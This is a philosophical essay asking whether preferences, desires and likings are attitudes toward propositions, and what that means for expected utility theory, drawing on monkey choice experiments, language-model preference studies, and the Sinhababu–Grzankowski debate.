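The philosopher James Joyce takes preferences to be all-things-considered judgements about desirability. This is the reading that most clearly requires propositional attitudes, because to judge that an apple is better than a pear is to take something to be true. But the proposition judged true is the whole comparison, and the things compared can still be fruit. So even if an agent must have propositional attitudes to have preferences, those preferences need not be *between* propositions.

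Wedgwood's objection to this reading starts from the fact that beliefs come in degrees. Suppose Ann is 51 per cent confident that a new job is better than her present one by 1 unit of value, and 49 per cent confident that it is worse by 100 units. She thinks the new job is probably better, but the expected difference in value is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100) = −48.49, so she would be foolish to take it. If people prefer whatever they think is probably better, a rational person will sometimes choose what she does not prefer.

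One could say instead that Ann prefers the option with the higher expected goodness, which is her old job. Such preferences automatically satisfy the coherence axioms if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But Wedgwood thinks Ann's beliefs about how good the jobs are already determine what she should choose, so we don't need to find her preferences and measure them with a utility function. He concludes that the Humean theory of rational choice fails. This is his name for the theory that rational people maximize expected utility, where utility measures how strongly they prefer things. In his view, they should maximize a kind of expected goodness.

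His conclusion depends on excluding the other readings, and he excludes one of them quickly. He sets aside dispositions to choose because he thinks rationality makes strict demands only on actual states of mind. Someone could be disposed to be 70 per cent confident of rain in one mood and 40 per cent confident of no rain in another without being irrational, as long as she is never in both moods at once. But a money pump does not require two states of mind at the same time. The traveller with three tickets loses money because of what she is disposed to do at each offer, which is at least one reason to criticize a set of dispositions.

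### From a theorem to a mind

Wedgwood's separate argument that not every rational person has a utility function bears directly on what preferences are about. The representation theorems for expected utility require an agent to rank infinitely many prospects. If having a preference means representing two prospects with concepts, each preference uses some of a person's limited mental resources, so nobody can have infinitely many. Since rationality cannot require the impossible, it cannot require a person to have all the preferences the theorems need.

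The usual remedy is to require only that a person's actual preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking. If there are many such extensions, a set of utility functions represents her preferences, and she may choose any option that is best according to at least one of them. The argument that human beings cannot have an infinite ranking assumes that they must represent each prospect separately in the mind. It has less force if preferences are dispositions, since a shopkeeper may be disposed to accept any price above £5 without having thought about each one.

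Even a person who satisfied every axiom might not have the beliefs and desires that a representation theorem assigns to her. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare her to a bank machine, which one can represent as a tireless human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, and that his degrees of belief and utilities are then replaced with Moriarty's while his preferences stay the same. The theorem still assigns Holmes the same numbers, although they no longer describe what he believes or values.

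A theorist needs a further assumption to connect the theorem's numbers with people's beliefs and desires, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate is either unsupported or uninteresting. The first candidate is that people really have the beliefs and utilities the theorem assigns. But psychologists have found many departures from expected utility, and some are familiar from everyday life. For example, people will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The second is only that the numbers would describe people who satisfied the axioms. But nobody has evidence about such people, and they could have reached the same preferences by a different rule. The third is to define "belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem yields. That makes the claim true, but no longer about belief and desire as we ordinarily understand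 them. It also makes the advice to maximize expected utility empty, because anyone with a utility function already does so.

Theorists who want only to predict choices can ignore this dilemma, but anyone who wants to know whether Ann's preferences are about propositions has to address it. Jeffrey's theorem assigns desirabilities to propositions, but if the assignment need not match anything in Ann's mind, its existence does not show that she has attitudes to those propositions.

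### Goals without given preferences

The classical theorems start from an agent's preferences, whereas McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from behaviour alone in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. An observer takes the intentional stance, in Daniel Dennett's sense, when she explains what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo assume that she knows the system's policy, which specifies how likely it is to take each action after any sequence of inputs and actions. She then looks for an imaginary environment, with a success signal that can occur at any step, in which this policy maximises the chance that the signal occurs at least once. The environment represents what the system believes, and the signal represents what it is trying to achieve.

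Every policy is optimal in some environment. If the policy is deterministic, there is also an environment in which it is the only optimal one, since the observer can imagine a world where any departure from what the system does leads to failure. A policy that involves chance can never be the only optimal one, because it mixes deterministic policies that would do equally well.

This resembles Shah's construction of a utility function for a twitching robot, but here the observer makes up the beliefs as well as the goal. That leaves far more freedom than the classical theorems do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes utilities except for their zero and unit, whereas two environments that explain the same behaviour may have almost nothing in common.

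The attributed beliefs can also be strange. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would produce a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B would produce a success. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Since it needs to succeed only once, its total chance of success is 0.9 if it chooses A and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 if it chooses B. It should therefore choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y, although it is probably in X. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer may always update the beliefs she attributes in this way, by supposing that the system has not yet succeeded.

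They do not claim that every such attribution is illuminating, and they note that their framework cannot yet identify the better ones. It also cannot distinguish the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework does show how little a propositional description requires. Success either occurs or does not, so the goal is in effect a proposition. An observer can therefore attribute a propositional goal to a thermostat, but she needs some other reason to think that the thermostat wants anything to be true.

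### Choosers without language

Economists have applied the theory of choice to rats, pigeons and monkeys, none of which can express its options in a that-clause. Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz did this with rhesus monkeys in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory* (2017). The monkeys repeatedly chose between bundles containing set amounts of two liquids. By varying the amounts, the experimenters found bundles that a monkey chose equally often, and so measured how much of one liquid it would give up for more of the other.

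The bundles that a monkey treated as equally good formed orderly curves that did not cross, and the curves predicted choices the experimenters had not used to draw them. The choices were transitive and satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing one bundle when another is available and then choosing the second when the first is available. A monkey does not always make the same choice between the same two bundles, so these results concern how often it chose each.

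In *Nonhuman primates satisfy utility maximization in compliance with the continuity axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2021), Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested the axioms for gambles by offering four male rhesus monkeys a choice between a middling gamble and a mixture of a better and a worse one. For a wide range of gambles, they found a mixing probability at which the monkeys were indifferent, as continuity requires.

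Choices conformed less well to independence. In *Risky choice* (2022), Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz gave three monkeys thousands of choices over several months, including versions of Allais's problem. The researchers altered both gambles in a pair in the same way and checked whether the monkeys' preference changed. It reversed in only 8 per cent of tests, but its strength changed in 46 per cent. A model in which the monkeys gave distorted weights to probabilities fitted their choices better than expected utility did, as it often does for people.

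So an animal without language can satisfy several of the axioms and violate independence much as humans do. On the choice reading, an animal that chooses in these ways has the preferences in question. The experiments do not show whether a monkey wants juice or wants it to be the case that it drinks juice, because every reward was a drink and the monkey would have chosen the same way in either case.

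*Advantages of Propositionalism* (Sinhababu 2015) reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's view that animals simply desire food, rather than desiring that they have food. To desire that they have food, animals would have to represent themselves and the relation of having. But most mammals do not recognize themselves in mirrors, and Thagard doubts that they can represent abstract relations. Since human hunger is probably much like theirs, he concludes that humans usually desire food in the same way.

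Timothy Schroeder has replied that Thagard requires too much for a mind to have propositional desires, and Sinhababu develops this reply with the example of a dog called Rover. Rover tries to eat his meat and to mate with Lassie, but he does not try to eat Lassie or mate with the meat. Desires just for the meat and for Lassie would not explain this difference, but desires that he eat the meat and that he mate with Lassie would. According to Sinhababu, whatever makes Rover try to eat the meat, rather than do something else with it, helps to make his desire a desire that he eat it. On this view, Rover can have that desire without having an abstract idea of eating or passing a mirror test.

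The disagreement is partly about what a proposition is. If propositions have parts, as sentences do, it is natural to ask whether Rover can represent the part that stands for himself, and his failing the mirror test looks relevant. If a proposition is a set of worlds, it has no such part, and Rover's desire can pick out the worlds in which he eats the meat because those are the worlds he tends to bring about. Sinhababu's version of propositionalism also allows the objects of desire to be properties, as Lewis proposed, so a dog can want to have the property of eating meat without thinking of itself as one dog among others.

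Sinhababu's reply requires so little for propositional content that one may worry a thermostat would have it too. He would presumably answer that a desire does more than direct behaviour. He thinks desires also explain what pleases an agent and what it pays attention to. This excludes thermostats, which are not pleased when the room warms up, but not monkeys. The monkeys' choices are therefore compatible with both Thagard's view and Sinhababu's, and more trials of the same kind would not decide between them.

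### Choosers that answer in words

The situation is nearly the reverse with language models, because experimenters usually describe the options to them in sentences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), collected 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as people surviving an illness or the model receiving something. They showed the model pairs of descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They repeated each question and changed the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

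They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model of the answers, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. As with the monkeys, the ranking comes from frequencies.

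Larger models gave more decisive answers with fewer cycles, and a single set of utilities fitted those answers better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about lotteries, the utility of each lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes in larger models. These results about the models' answers are striking because nobody had trained the models to satisfy the axioms of decision theory.

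The models' consistent answers are much weaker evidence about the objects of preference. The question asked the models to compare states of the world, so the options were already propositions. If the models had instead ranked the words "apple", "pear" and "plum" transitively, a utility function would have fitted those answers just as well. Consistent answers also don't show that a model has an attitude to the outcomes described. A model might have learned which descriptions people tend to rank higher, and its answers could then be orderly because human writing about values is orderly. On the choice reading, such a model would still have preferences, but they would be between answers to a question, because the model never received any of the outcomes, whereas the monkeys did receive the juice.

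Other experiments cast doubt on whether such answers are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the related practice of using surveys to measure a model's cultural values. They found that models' answers varied greatly with question format, and that small changes of method could alter an evaluation's conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over some such changes, so this finding does not refute theirs, but averaging can hide the sensitivity. If a model always chose the first option, it would choose each outcome half the time when the order was varied, and would therefore look indifferent between all outcomes.

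If a language model's preferences were between sets of worlds, it would rank an outcome in the same place however the experimenter described it. Experimenters could test this by describing each outcome in several equivalent ways and checking whether its rank stays the same. The people who chose differently when a leaflet counted deaths instead of survivors failed the same test, so failing it does not show that a chooser has no preferences, but it does suggest that the chooser is responding partly to the wording. Experimenters could also let the model act and see whether it brings about the outcomes it ranked highest. For a monkey, the corresponding test would be to vary what it can do with the juice, for example by letting it store some or give some to another monkey.

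## Wanting and liking things

If monkeys could store their juice or give some of it away, an experimenter might find out what they want to do with it. A propositionalist would take the result to show what each monkey desires to be the case. An opponent such as Thagard could reply that a monkey simply wants juice, and that what it does with the juice is a separate question. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in the case of people, and about liking, loving and fearing as well as wanting. The differences matter for expected utility theory because some of its axioms make sense for wanting but not for liking.

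### The case against propositionalism

Grzankowski's argument that some attitudes are not propositional has four main premises:

1. People successfully explain and predict behaviour by saying that someone fears snakes or likes Sally.
2. If these explanations succeed, the fear and the liking are real.
3. The objects of these attitudes are the ones we name, such as snakes and Sally, unless there is good reason to think otherwise.
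4. There is no such reason, because these attitudes neither reduce to attitudes to propositions nor depend on them.

Explanations of this kind are common. If a man fears snakes and believes a pit contains them, we expect him to stay away from it. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske argued that the success of everyday explanations shows that beliefs and desires are real, and it would be odd to accept their argument for belief but not for fear.

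Inferring the object of an attitude from the words we use for it is more controversial. In "Three Dogmas of Desire" (2006), Talbot Brewer attacked the claim that we can express any desire as a desire that something be so, without distorting it or leaving anything out. In a passage Sinhababu quotes, Brewer says that people who aren't philosophers mostly speak of desiring a thing, such as a Harley Davidson or the fields of their youth, or, most often, a person. He thought that desires to do something also resist translation. On the view he opposed, every desire for a thing or person corresponds to a proposition whose truth is necessary and sufficient for attaining what is desired. Such a proposition is easy to suggest for the motorcycle, but much harder for the fields of one's youth.

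In "Against Propositionalism" (2007), Michelle Montague argued that all desires depend on a more basic attitude, liking, which has no propositional analysis. A person can like chocolate, a colour or certain pictures in a museum, and liking chocolate need not mean liking to have it. Montague accepted that beliefs are propositional and did not directly deny that desires are. But if she is right, even someone whose desires are all about propositions has those desires because of attitudes that are not about propositions.

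Everyday wording doesn't settle whether an attitude is propositional, however. Grzankowski and Montague, in *Non-Propositional Intentionality*, describe Mark Sainsbury's view that a report can be true without matching the structure of the thought it reports. For example, "Galileo is thinking of the number seven" might be true because he is thinking that seven is prime. In the same way, "Tom likes Sally" might be true because of some propositional attitude of Tom's. So the argument depends on whether anyone can find propositional attitudes that make such reports true.

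### Two attempted reductions

Attitudes towards things might be analysed as attitudes towards propositions. Perhaps for Tom to like Sally is for him to like that she is nice. But Grzankowski points out that Tom could be a masochist who regards her niceness as an obstacle and likes her anyway. A looser analysis would require only that Tom like that Sally has some feature. This is too permissive, since Barack Obama liked that Osama bin Laden was dead but did not like bin Laden. It doesn't help to say that Tom likes that Sally gives him pleasure, either. Someone can like a dog that only causes her trouble, and she can like that a masseuse eases her back without liking the masseuse.

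These analyses also get the object of liking wrong. If John likes Sally, he likes Sally herself, not that something is true of her. He might like that she is pretty without liking her.

A propositionalist can retreat to the weaker claim that attitudes to things depend, or supervene, on propositional attitudes. Liking Sally may then involve different beliefs and desires in different people, and there may be no general definition of it. But whenever someone likes her, some of his propositional attitudes must together be enough to make it true that he does. Two people with exactly the same propositional attitudes must therefore like and fear the same things.

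Grzankowski doubts that there is always such a set of attitudes. Suppose Jones believes that snakes are scary to him, wants to be far away from them and fears that they will bite him. He might still not be afraid of snakes. Perhaps a bad therapist gave him the belief, he wants to keep away because he thinks snakes tend to explode, and he fears a bite because fang marks would spoil his chances in a swimsuit competition. The example shows that the three attitudes are not enough for being afraid of snakes, but Jones has each of them for an odd reason. A propositionalist could also require him to want to keep away from snakes for its own sake. That would exclude Jones, but it would include someone who merely finds snakes disgusting, so the propositionalist would have to add something else.

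Grzankowski also describes two people who seem to have the same propositional attitudes but different fears. He begins with an experiment S. M. Smith published in 1977. Smith took six great kiskadees, a kind of bird, from covered nests just after their eyes had opened, raised them in captivity and offered them painted wooden rods. The birds gave strong alarm calls at rods with the coloured rings of a deadly coral snake but not at the other rods. This suggests that an animal can fear something before it has met it.

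Imagine two populations of intelligent creatures, only one of which evolved among deadly snakes. Adam comes from that population and Barry from the other. They grow up in identical surroundings and never see a snake. Both say that snakes aren't dangerous and that they would like to see one. But Adam's twin panicked when shown a snake, while Barry's twin stayed calm. It seems that Adam fears snakes and Barry doesn't, even though they believe and want the same things.

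Sinhababu answers that Adam has a further propositional attitude, perhaps an innate fear of being near snakes. His fright would increase as a snake came closer, but not if it coiled itself into the shape of the second letter of his name. An account of his fear must distinguish these two relations to the snake, and "Adam fears snakes" does not. This seems a fair reply. The evidence that Adam and Barry have the same propositional attitudes comes from what they say and do when there are no snakes around, but they would behave differently near one. If that difference is enough for Adam to fear snakes, it could also be enough for him to fear being near them. Grzankowski accepts that a convinced propositionalist will conclude that there must be a hidden propositional attitude, but he sees no reason for anyone else to do so.

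### The fan and the cannibal

Sinhababu also gives two arguments for propositionalism. The first is about when people desire the same thing. Jenny, a fan of the actor Johnny Depp, wants to make love to him. Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. We could say that each desires Depp. But if Depp himself were the object of both desires, Jenny and Charles would desire the same thing, and it would be bizarre to say that they do. If the objects are instead the propositions that Jenny makes love to Depp and that Charles eats him, they desire different things.

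An objectualist could say that Jenny and Charles both desire Depp, but for different reasons. Sinhababu replies that their reasons must differ because of some difference between their minds, and the obvious candidate is that Jenny desires that she make love to Depp and Charles desires that he eat him. Their different beliefs could also explain this, since Jenny thinks Depp would make a good lover and Charles thinks he would make a good dinner. But they care about these kinds of goodness because of what they already want.

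The second argument is about explanation. Desires are supposed to explain what people do, what pleases them and what they pay attention to. Suppose that Jenny also desires chocolate, a diamond necklace and a goldfish. Given the chance, she will eat the chocolate, wear the necklace and keep the goldfish in her aquarium. She will not wear the chocolate or try to keep Depp in the aquarium. A list of the objects she desires does not predict any of this, but a list of propositions does. (Sinhababu's dog Rover illustrates the same point.)

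Sinhababu concludes that to desire a thing is to desire that some state of affairs involving it obtain, and that talk of desiring things is shorthand. We can say just that Jenny wants chocolate because our listeners know what people usually do with chocolate, and we say more when they might guess wrong. He has no formula for working out which state of affairs the shorthand stands for.

Sinhababu extends both arguments to liking. If Tim likes the taste of chocolate and Lou likes to look at its smooth brown surface, they like different things. An objectualist can explain this by saying that they like different properties of chocolate. So Sinhababu adds Teresa and Lisa, who both care only about things that look and taste like chocolate. Teresa likes to taste such things, and Lisa likes to look at them. The same two properties matter to both women, but they like doing different things. In Sinhababu's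 own account, liking something means that sensing or imagining that it is so causes pleasure. You like riding motorcycles if sensing or imagining that you are riding one pleases you, even if imagining that you are eating one doesn't.

One could avoid this conclusion by making the relation, such as eating or wearing, part of the attitude. Jenny would then have an attitude of desiring-to-eat towards chocolate and an attitude of desiring-to-wear towards a necklace. Sinhababu objects that this requires a great many kinds of attitude and doesn't explain why they all motivate action, direct our attention and please us when we imagine their fulfilment. These shared effects are no mystery if the attitudes are all desires with different propositions as their objects, and we need propositions anyway to describe beliefs.

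These arguments are strong for wanting and for liking food, but weaker for liking people. A single verb, such as "eat", can capture what Teresa likes doing with chocolate, but Tom may like Sally even if there is nothing in particular he likes doing with her. Sinhababu suggests that loving someone may be a rich collection of propositional attitudes, including a desire that the person be happy. He does not list the rest of the collection, and he considers it an open question whether some part of love can't be analyzed this way.

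### What the shorthand view predicts

Grzankowski (2016), in *Limits of Propositionalism*, concedes that if the main role of desire is to motivate people, or to determine when they will be satisfied, then Sinhababu is right that we will always need propositional desires. There is also linguistic evidence for propositional desires. "Sally will want a car tomorrow" can mean that she will start wanting a car tomorrow, or that she will want to have it tomorrow. The second meaning makes sense if the sentence contains an unspoken "to have" for "tomorrow" to modify. "Sally will like Bill tomorrow" can only mean that tomorrow is when she will like him.

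The concession depends on the role of desire, which is disputed. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the view that desires are motivational states the main dogma about desires, and contrast it with the view that they are positive evaluations. If desiring Sally is evaluating her positively, it may be more like liking her than Grzankowski allows.

He still holds that people can like, love, fear and hate things, though he accepts that these attitudes can also be propositional. A person can like Sally and also like that she is in town this week. He accepts everything the propositionalist accepts and adds more, so cases in which we need a propositional attitude to explain something don't count against his view. To count against it, such a case would have to show that what he adds is false or useless.

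The example of the fan and the cannibal also works with liking instead of desire. If Jenny likes Depp and Charles likes Depp, it seems to follow that there is someone they both like, and Grzankowski thinks it does. We may hesitate to say that they like the same thing because we are thinking of their propositional likings, which are different. But in another sense they do like the same thing, namely Depp.

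Grzankowski thinks that likings can help explain what people want and do. For example, he wants his brother to be happy because he loves him. Someone stays away from a party because she hates gin and believes that only gin will be served. Two people have the same desire to be far away from Jones, and their attitudes to him explain why each has it, since one fears him and the other dislikes him.

Sinhababu would have to treat these explanations as shorthand for propositional ones. Grzankowski's most original argument is that if they were shorthand, the sentences would have meanings that they don't have. It uses a distinction that the philosopher W. V. Quine drew in 1956. "Sally wants a sloop" can mean that she wants a specific boat, such as HMS Resolution. It can also mean that she only wants relief from what Quine called "slooplessness", so any sloop would do. But "Bill fears a man" has only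 the specific meaning. It always makes sense to ask which man Bill fears, and one cannot hate a horse without hating a particular horse.

Sentences with that-clauses, by contrast, can have a non-specific meaning. "Jones fears that a disease will kill him" can be true when Jones has no particular disease in mind. If "Jones fears a disease" were short for such a sentence, it should have a non-specific meaning too, but it doesn't. Grzankowski expects the same result for any that-clause a propositionalist might choose. A possible counterexample is "Jones loves a good bottle of wine", where no particular bottle is in question. He replies that this sentence generalizes over many occasions, and that on each one Jones loves a particular bottle.

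This argument is about sentences, so a propositionalist can accept it and still hold that Jones fears a disease because of some propositional attitude to a specific disease. Grzankowski sees two problems with this reply. First, it undermines the argument from Jenny and Charles, because it grants that both stand in the relation of liking to Depp. Second, it risks making good explanations empty. Suppose a man believes snakes are dangerous because he is afraid of them. If his fear simply consisted in that belief, he would believe it because he believed it.

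His other example of an empty explanation is less convincing. A friend keeps fearing that small, leashed and even toothless dogs will hurt him, and explains this by saying he has a fear of dogs. Grzankowski thinks this would explain nothing if a fear of dogs were just a fear that dogs will harm him. But a general fear that dogs will harm him could explain why he fears that *this* dog will, just as a general distrust of politicians can explain why somebody distrusts the mayor.

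According to Grzankowski and Montague, John Searle argued in 1983 that all attitudes directed at something are fundamentally propositional, but he later changed his mind because of the case of boredom. A friend's complaints about the weather can bore you, but so can the friend himself, and Searle could find no proposition involved in being bored by the friend. He still thought that desires are propositional, and that emotions such as love are strong desires, usually caused by beliefs. Grzankowski disagrees with him about love but agrees that desire is propositional and that some attitudes are not.

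### Liking Sally more than Bill

Neither Sinhababu nor Grzankowski applies his view to the axioms of expected utility in these papers, so the argument here goes beyond theirs. It starts from a contrast in Grzankowski's *Non-Propositional Attitudes*. A belief is true or false, and a desire is satisfied or frustrated. But if John loves Bill, it makes no sense to ask when his love is true or satisfied, because no state of affairs would count as its coming true.

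This contrast holds even if propositions are sets of possible worlds. Elisabeth Camp sets that account aside because it could make the dispute trivial. Pictures and maps also divide the possibilities into those that fit them and those that don't, so too many representations would count as propositional. But John's love for Bill does not divide the possibilities. This matters for decision theory, which is about options that may or may not come about.

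Suppose that Tom likes Sally more than Bill and Bill more than Carl. Completeness and transitivity both make sense for his likings. If he also said that he liked Carl more than Sally, we would suspect that he was comparing them in different respects, as Clara did with her painters, or that he had made a mistake. If his likings are complete and transitive, numbers can represent their order. (Someone who both loves and hates Sally is harder to place.)

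The independence and continuity axioms require mixtures, such as a fair coin toss that gets Tom Sally on heads and Bill on tails. Getting Sally could mean that she comes to dinner, is his partner at bridge or inherits his house, so Tom has nothing to rank until someone says what would happen with each person.

How much Tom likes Bill, Sally and Carl does not by itself fix a utility function, because his ranking of gambles over them depends on what the coin decides. Suppose it decides who comes to dinner, and Tom is indifferent between having Bill for certain and having an 80 per cent chance of Sally, with Carl otherwise. On a scale from 0 for Carl to 1 for Sally, Bill gets 0.8, and an even chance of Sally or Bill gets 0.9. Now suppose the coin decides who helps Tom move a piano. Bill is strong, Carl is less so, and Sally has a bad back. If Tom is indifferent between Carl and an even chance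 of Bill or Sally, then on a scale from 0 for Sally to 1 for Bill, Carl and the even chance both get 0.5. The even chance is therefore better than Bill at dinner but worse than Bill at the piano, although Tom likes all three people exactly as much in both cases.

Tom can be unsure who somebody is without having a mixture of likings for that person. Suppose he gets an anonymous letter that he thinks is equally likely to be from Sally or Bill. If Sally wrote it, he likes the writer as much as he likes Sally, so it doesn't follow from his uncertainty that he likes the writer to a degree halfway between his liking for Sally and his liking for Bill. He may well have a middling hope about meeting the writer, but that is an attitude to a meeting, not to a person.

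Grzankowski's examples from language fit this result. Tom can want Sally or Bill to come to dinner without minding which, and a gamble offers him this kind of open prospect. But "Tom likes Sally or Bill" normally means that he likes one of them and the speaker isn't sure which. Unlike liking, wanting can leave open which of several things would satisfy it. Jeffrey's averaging axiom therefore doesn't apply to liking, because there is no person "Sally-or-Bill" for Tom to like.

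A 60 per cent chance of an apple is easy to understand. If Sinhababu is right about shorthand, this is because we know what people usually do with apples. A gamble is harder to understand when its prizes have no usual purpose. For example, a sculptor who likes marble more than bronze cannot rank an even chance of marble or bronze until she knows how much of each she would receive and whether she may carve the marble.

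### Connecting liking to expected utility

A theorist who believes in likings could treat them as causes of preferences about states of affairs. Because Tom likes Sally more than he likes Bill, he prefers that Sally rather than Bill come to dinner, and this preference can satisfy all the axioms. Grzankowski's explanations have this form, since love for a brother leads to a desire that he be happy. Montague's view that desires depend on likings also fits this approach well.

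The drawback is that no rule derives preferences from likings. Tom may like Sally more than Bill but prefer that Bill rather than Sally get a job in Sydney, because he doesn't want Sally to leave. So two people with the same likings can have different utility functions. Coherence arguments would then affect likings only indirectly. If Tom's preferences about dinner guests formed a cycle, a money pump could give him a reason to change one of those preferences, but not a reason to like anybody more or less.

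The theorist could instead put the liked things themselves into the set of lotteries, as Herstein and Milnor's theorem allows. This works fairly well for the monkeys' juice, because a monkey that receives juice in an experiment can do little except drink it. For Sally and Bill, the theorist has to say what a mixture of the two means. If "Sally" in the lottery stands for an evening with Sally, the name is short for a state of affairs, as Sinhababu says names are in ordinary desire reports. Without some such interpretation, the set may formally obey the three rules for mixtures, but nobody could tell whether Tom satisfied independence, and the utilities would measure nothing. O'Callaghan's partial mixture sets might allow Sally and Bill to be ranked without being mixed. We could then tell from the numbers that Tom likes Sally more, but we could not use gambles to measure how much more.

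A theorist could also say that likings are outside the theory's scope. Expected utility theory has no axioms for headaches or walking speed, though both affect people's choices, and likings might be similar. This is the simplest option and requires no new assumptions, but it conflicts with the view that a coherent agent's utility function captures everything that matters to the agent. Tom's utility function might include the value to him of Sally coming to dinner, getting a job or recovering from an illness, but not the fact that he likes her. If he fell out with her, dozens of these values would change together. A theory without likings could represent each change but could not explain why they happened at once.

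It seems best to treat likings as causes of preferences and leave them outside the axioms. The theory would then describe preferences between states of affairs, and psychology would explain where those preferences come from. A propositionalist could accept this division, since the axioms apply whether or not Tom's liking is just a collection of desires. The answer does affect the psychological explanation, because if loving a brother partly consists in wanting him to be happy, the love can't be a wholly separate cause of that desire.

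### Acting for reasons without propositional desires

On a common account of action, a person acts for a reason when she wants something to be true, believes that an action will make it true, and acts because of this desire and belief. Grzankowski mentions, as one motive for propositionalism, that we could not set out this kind of practical reasoning without propositions. If Nora wants to be out of the rain and believes that going inside will get her out of it, her desire and belief are connected by the content they share. Grzankowski and Montague report a similar point from David Lewis, that we sometimes explain how attitudes cause one another by citing logical relations between their objects, and cars and bicycles do not stand in logical relations.

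Suppose that Nora has beliefs, likings and fears but no propositional desires. She fears Jones, hears him come into the kitchen, and leaves through the back door. "She left because she is afraid of Jones" seems to explain what she did, and it mentions no desire that anything be the case. Perhaps fear by itself disposes people to avoid what they fear, just as liking disposes them to approach what they like. The kind of attitude would then explain why someone acts one way rather than another, as the desired proposition does in the usual account.

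Sinhababu would say that this tendency is already a fear of being near Jones, since it leads Nora specifically to get away from him. But even if we reject that description, her attitudes do not explain much. Suppose that Nora likes Sally, who lives abroad, and believes that Sally will visit next month if Nora writes to her today. Sally is not there for Nora to approach today. The belief gives Nora a reason to write only if she cares whether Sally comes, and Sally's coming is something that may or may not happen. If liking Sally were enough to make Nora write, it would be functioning as a desire that Sally come.

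So whether Nora can act for reasons depends on what acting for a reason requires. If her attitude and belief only have to make sense of what she does, she acts for a reason when she leaves the kitchen. If she must see her action as a means to some end, she needs ends, and it is hard to describe an end without saying what would count as achieving it. Grzankowski does not need to claim that anyone is like Nora, because on his view people have propositional desires as well as likings. A person who likes Sally and also wants her to visit has a reason to write the letter, and she can explain why she wants the visit by saying that she likes Sally.

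## Wanting to act and wanting an outcome

When Nora writes to Sally so that Sally will visit, Nora acts to bring about a state of affairs. But suppose she writes because she wants to keep her promise to send Sally a letter every month. A propositionalist would call this a desire that she keep her promise, or that her promise be kept. Some philosophers reply that the object of her desire is the action itself, not the state of affairs in which she has performed it.

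Wanting to act and wanting an outcome are easy to confuse, because if Nora keeps her promise, it is also true that her promise is kept. The difference matters for expected utility theory, in which an act's value depends on the outcomes it may have. If people sometimes want to act without wanting an outcome, the theory could predict all their choices correctly and still be wrong about why they make them.

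### The standard account of action

The philosopher Paul Hurley thinks that the usual theory of action, which philosophers call the Standard Story, leaves no room for desires of this kind. Donald Davidson and Carl Hempel developed the theory in the 1960s. Wittgenstein had asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. According to the Standard Story, the remainder is a desire and a belief that cause the movement in the right way and supply the reason for it. For example, Nora goes inside because she wants to get out of the rain and believes that going inside will get her out of it.

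Hurley (2017), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, finds three commitments in this account:

1. Desires and beliefs rationalize intentional actions, which means that they supply the agent's reasons for them.
2. These desires and beliefs are propositional attitudes, so a that-clause can express each of them.
3. The objects of these attitudes are states of affairs.

A desire to go for a walk seems to be a counterexample to the Standard Story, since its object looks like an action rather than a state of affairs. Defenders of the Standard Story answer that its object is the state of affairs of one's going for a walk. The walk is then both what the walker brings about and how she brings it about. Thomas Nagel called this a "degenerate case" of promoting an event.

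Together, the commitments imply that every reason to act is a reason to bring about some state of affairs. Hurley argues that this strongly favours consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by how good their outcomes are. If Nora can only have reasons to bring things about, she cannot have a basic reason to keep her promise out of respect for Sally. Kantians think she has such a reason, so the theory of action would count against them before anyone had made a moral argument.

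### Three ways to resist

T. M. Scanlon denies that desires rationalize actions in the way the Standard Story claims. He holds that to intend to do something, one must see a reason for doing it, and that desires are not a further source of motivation. On this view, Nora's reason for writing is that she promised, and her wanting to write adds nothing to that reason.

Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024), thinks that Scanlon gives desires too small a role in deciding what to do. Scanlon holds that believing something involves both judging that the evidence supports it and having certain dispositions, such as feeling convinced and using the belief in further reasoning. To Hurley, desires seem to combine judgement and disposition in the same way, so they should matter as much in deciding what to do as beliefs do in deciding what is true. Hurley suspects that Scanlon resists this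 conclusion because he still assumes that the object of a desire is a state of affairs. On that assumption, desires can only give us reasons to bring things about, and Scanlon thinks many of our reasons are of other kinds.

Followers of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accept that desires can rationalize actions but deny that these desires are propositional. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" and expect her to answer with her reason. Michael Thompson, Richard Moran and Martin Stone emphasize that the answer is often another action. A father might say that he is breaking eggs because he is making pancakes, and that he is making pancakes because he is cooking his sons their favourite breakfast. Each larger action explains the smaller one that is part of it, and neither answer mentions a state of affairs.

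One could reply that such a series of answers must end in a state of affairs, such as the boys' being fed and happy. This is plausible for breakfast but less so for a walk, which a person may take without wanting anything to come of it. Hurley worries instead that Thompson's arguments seem to show that no desires are propositional. But someone who wants a celebrity to come to her fundraiser does seem to want something to be the case.

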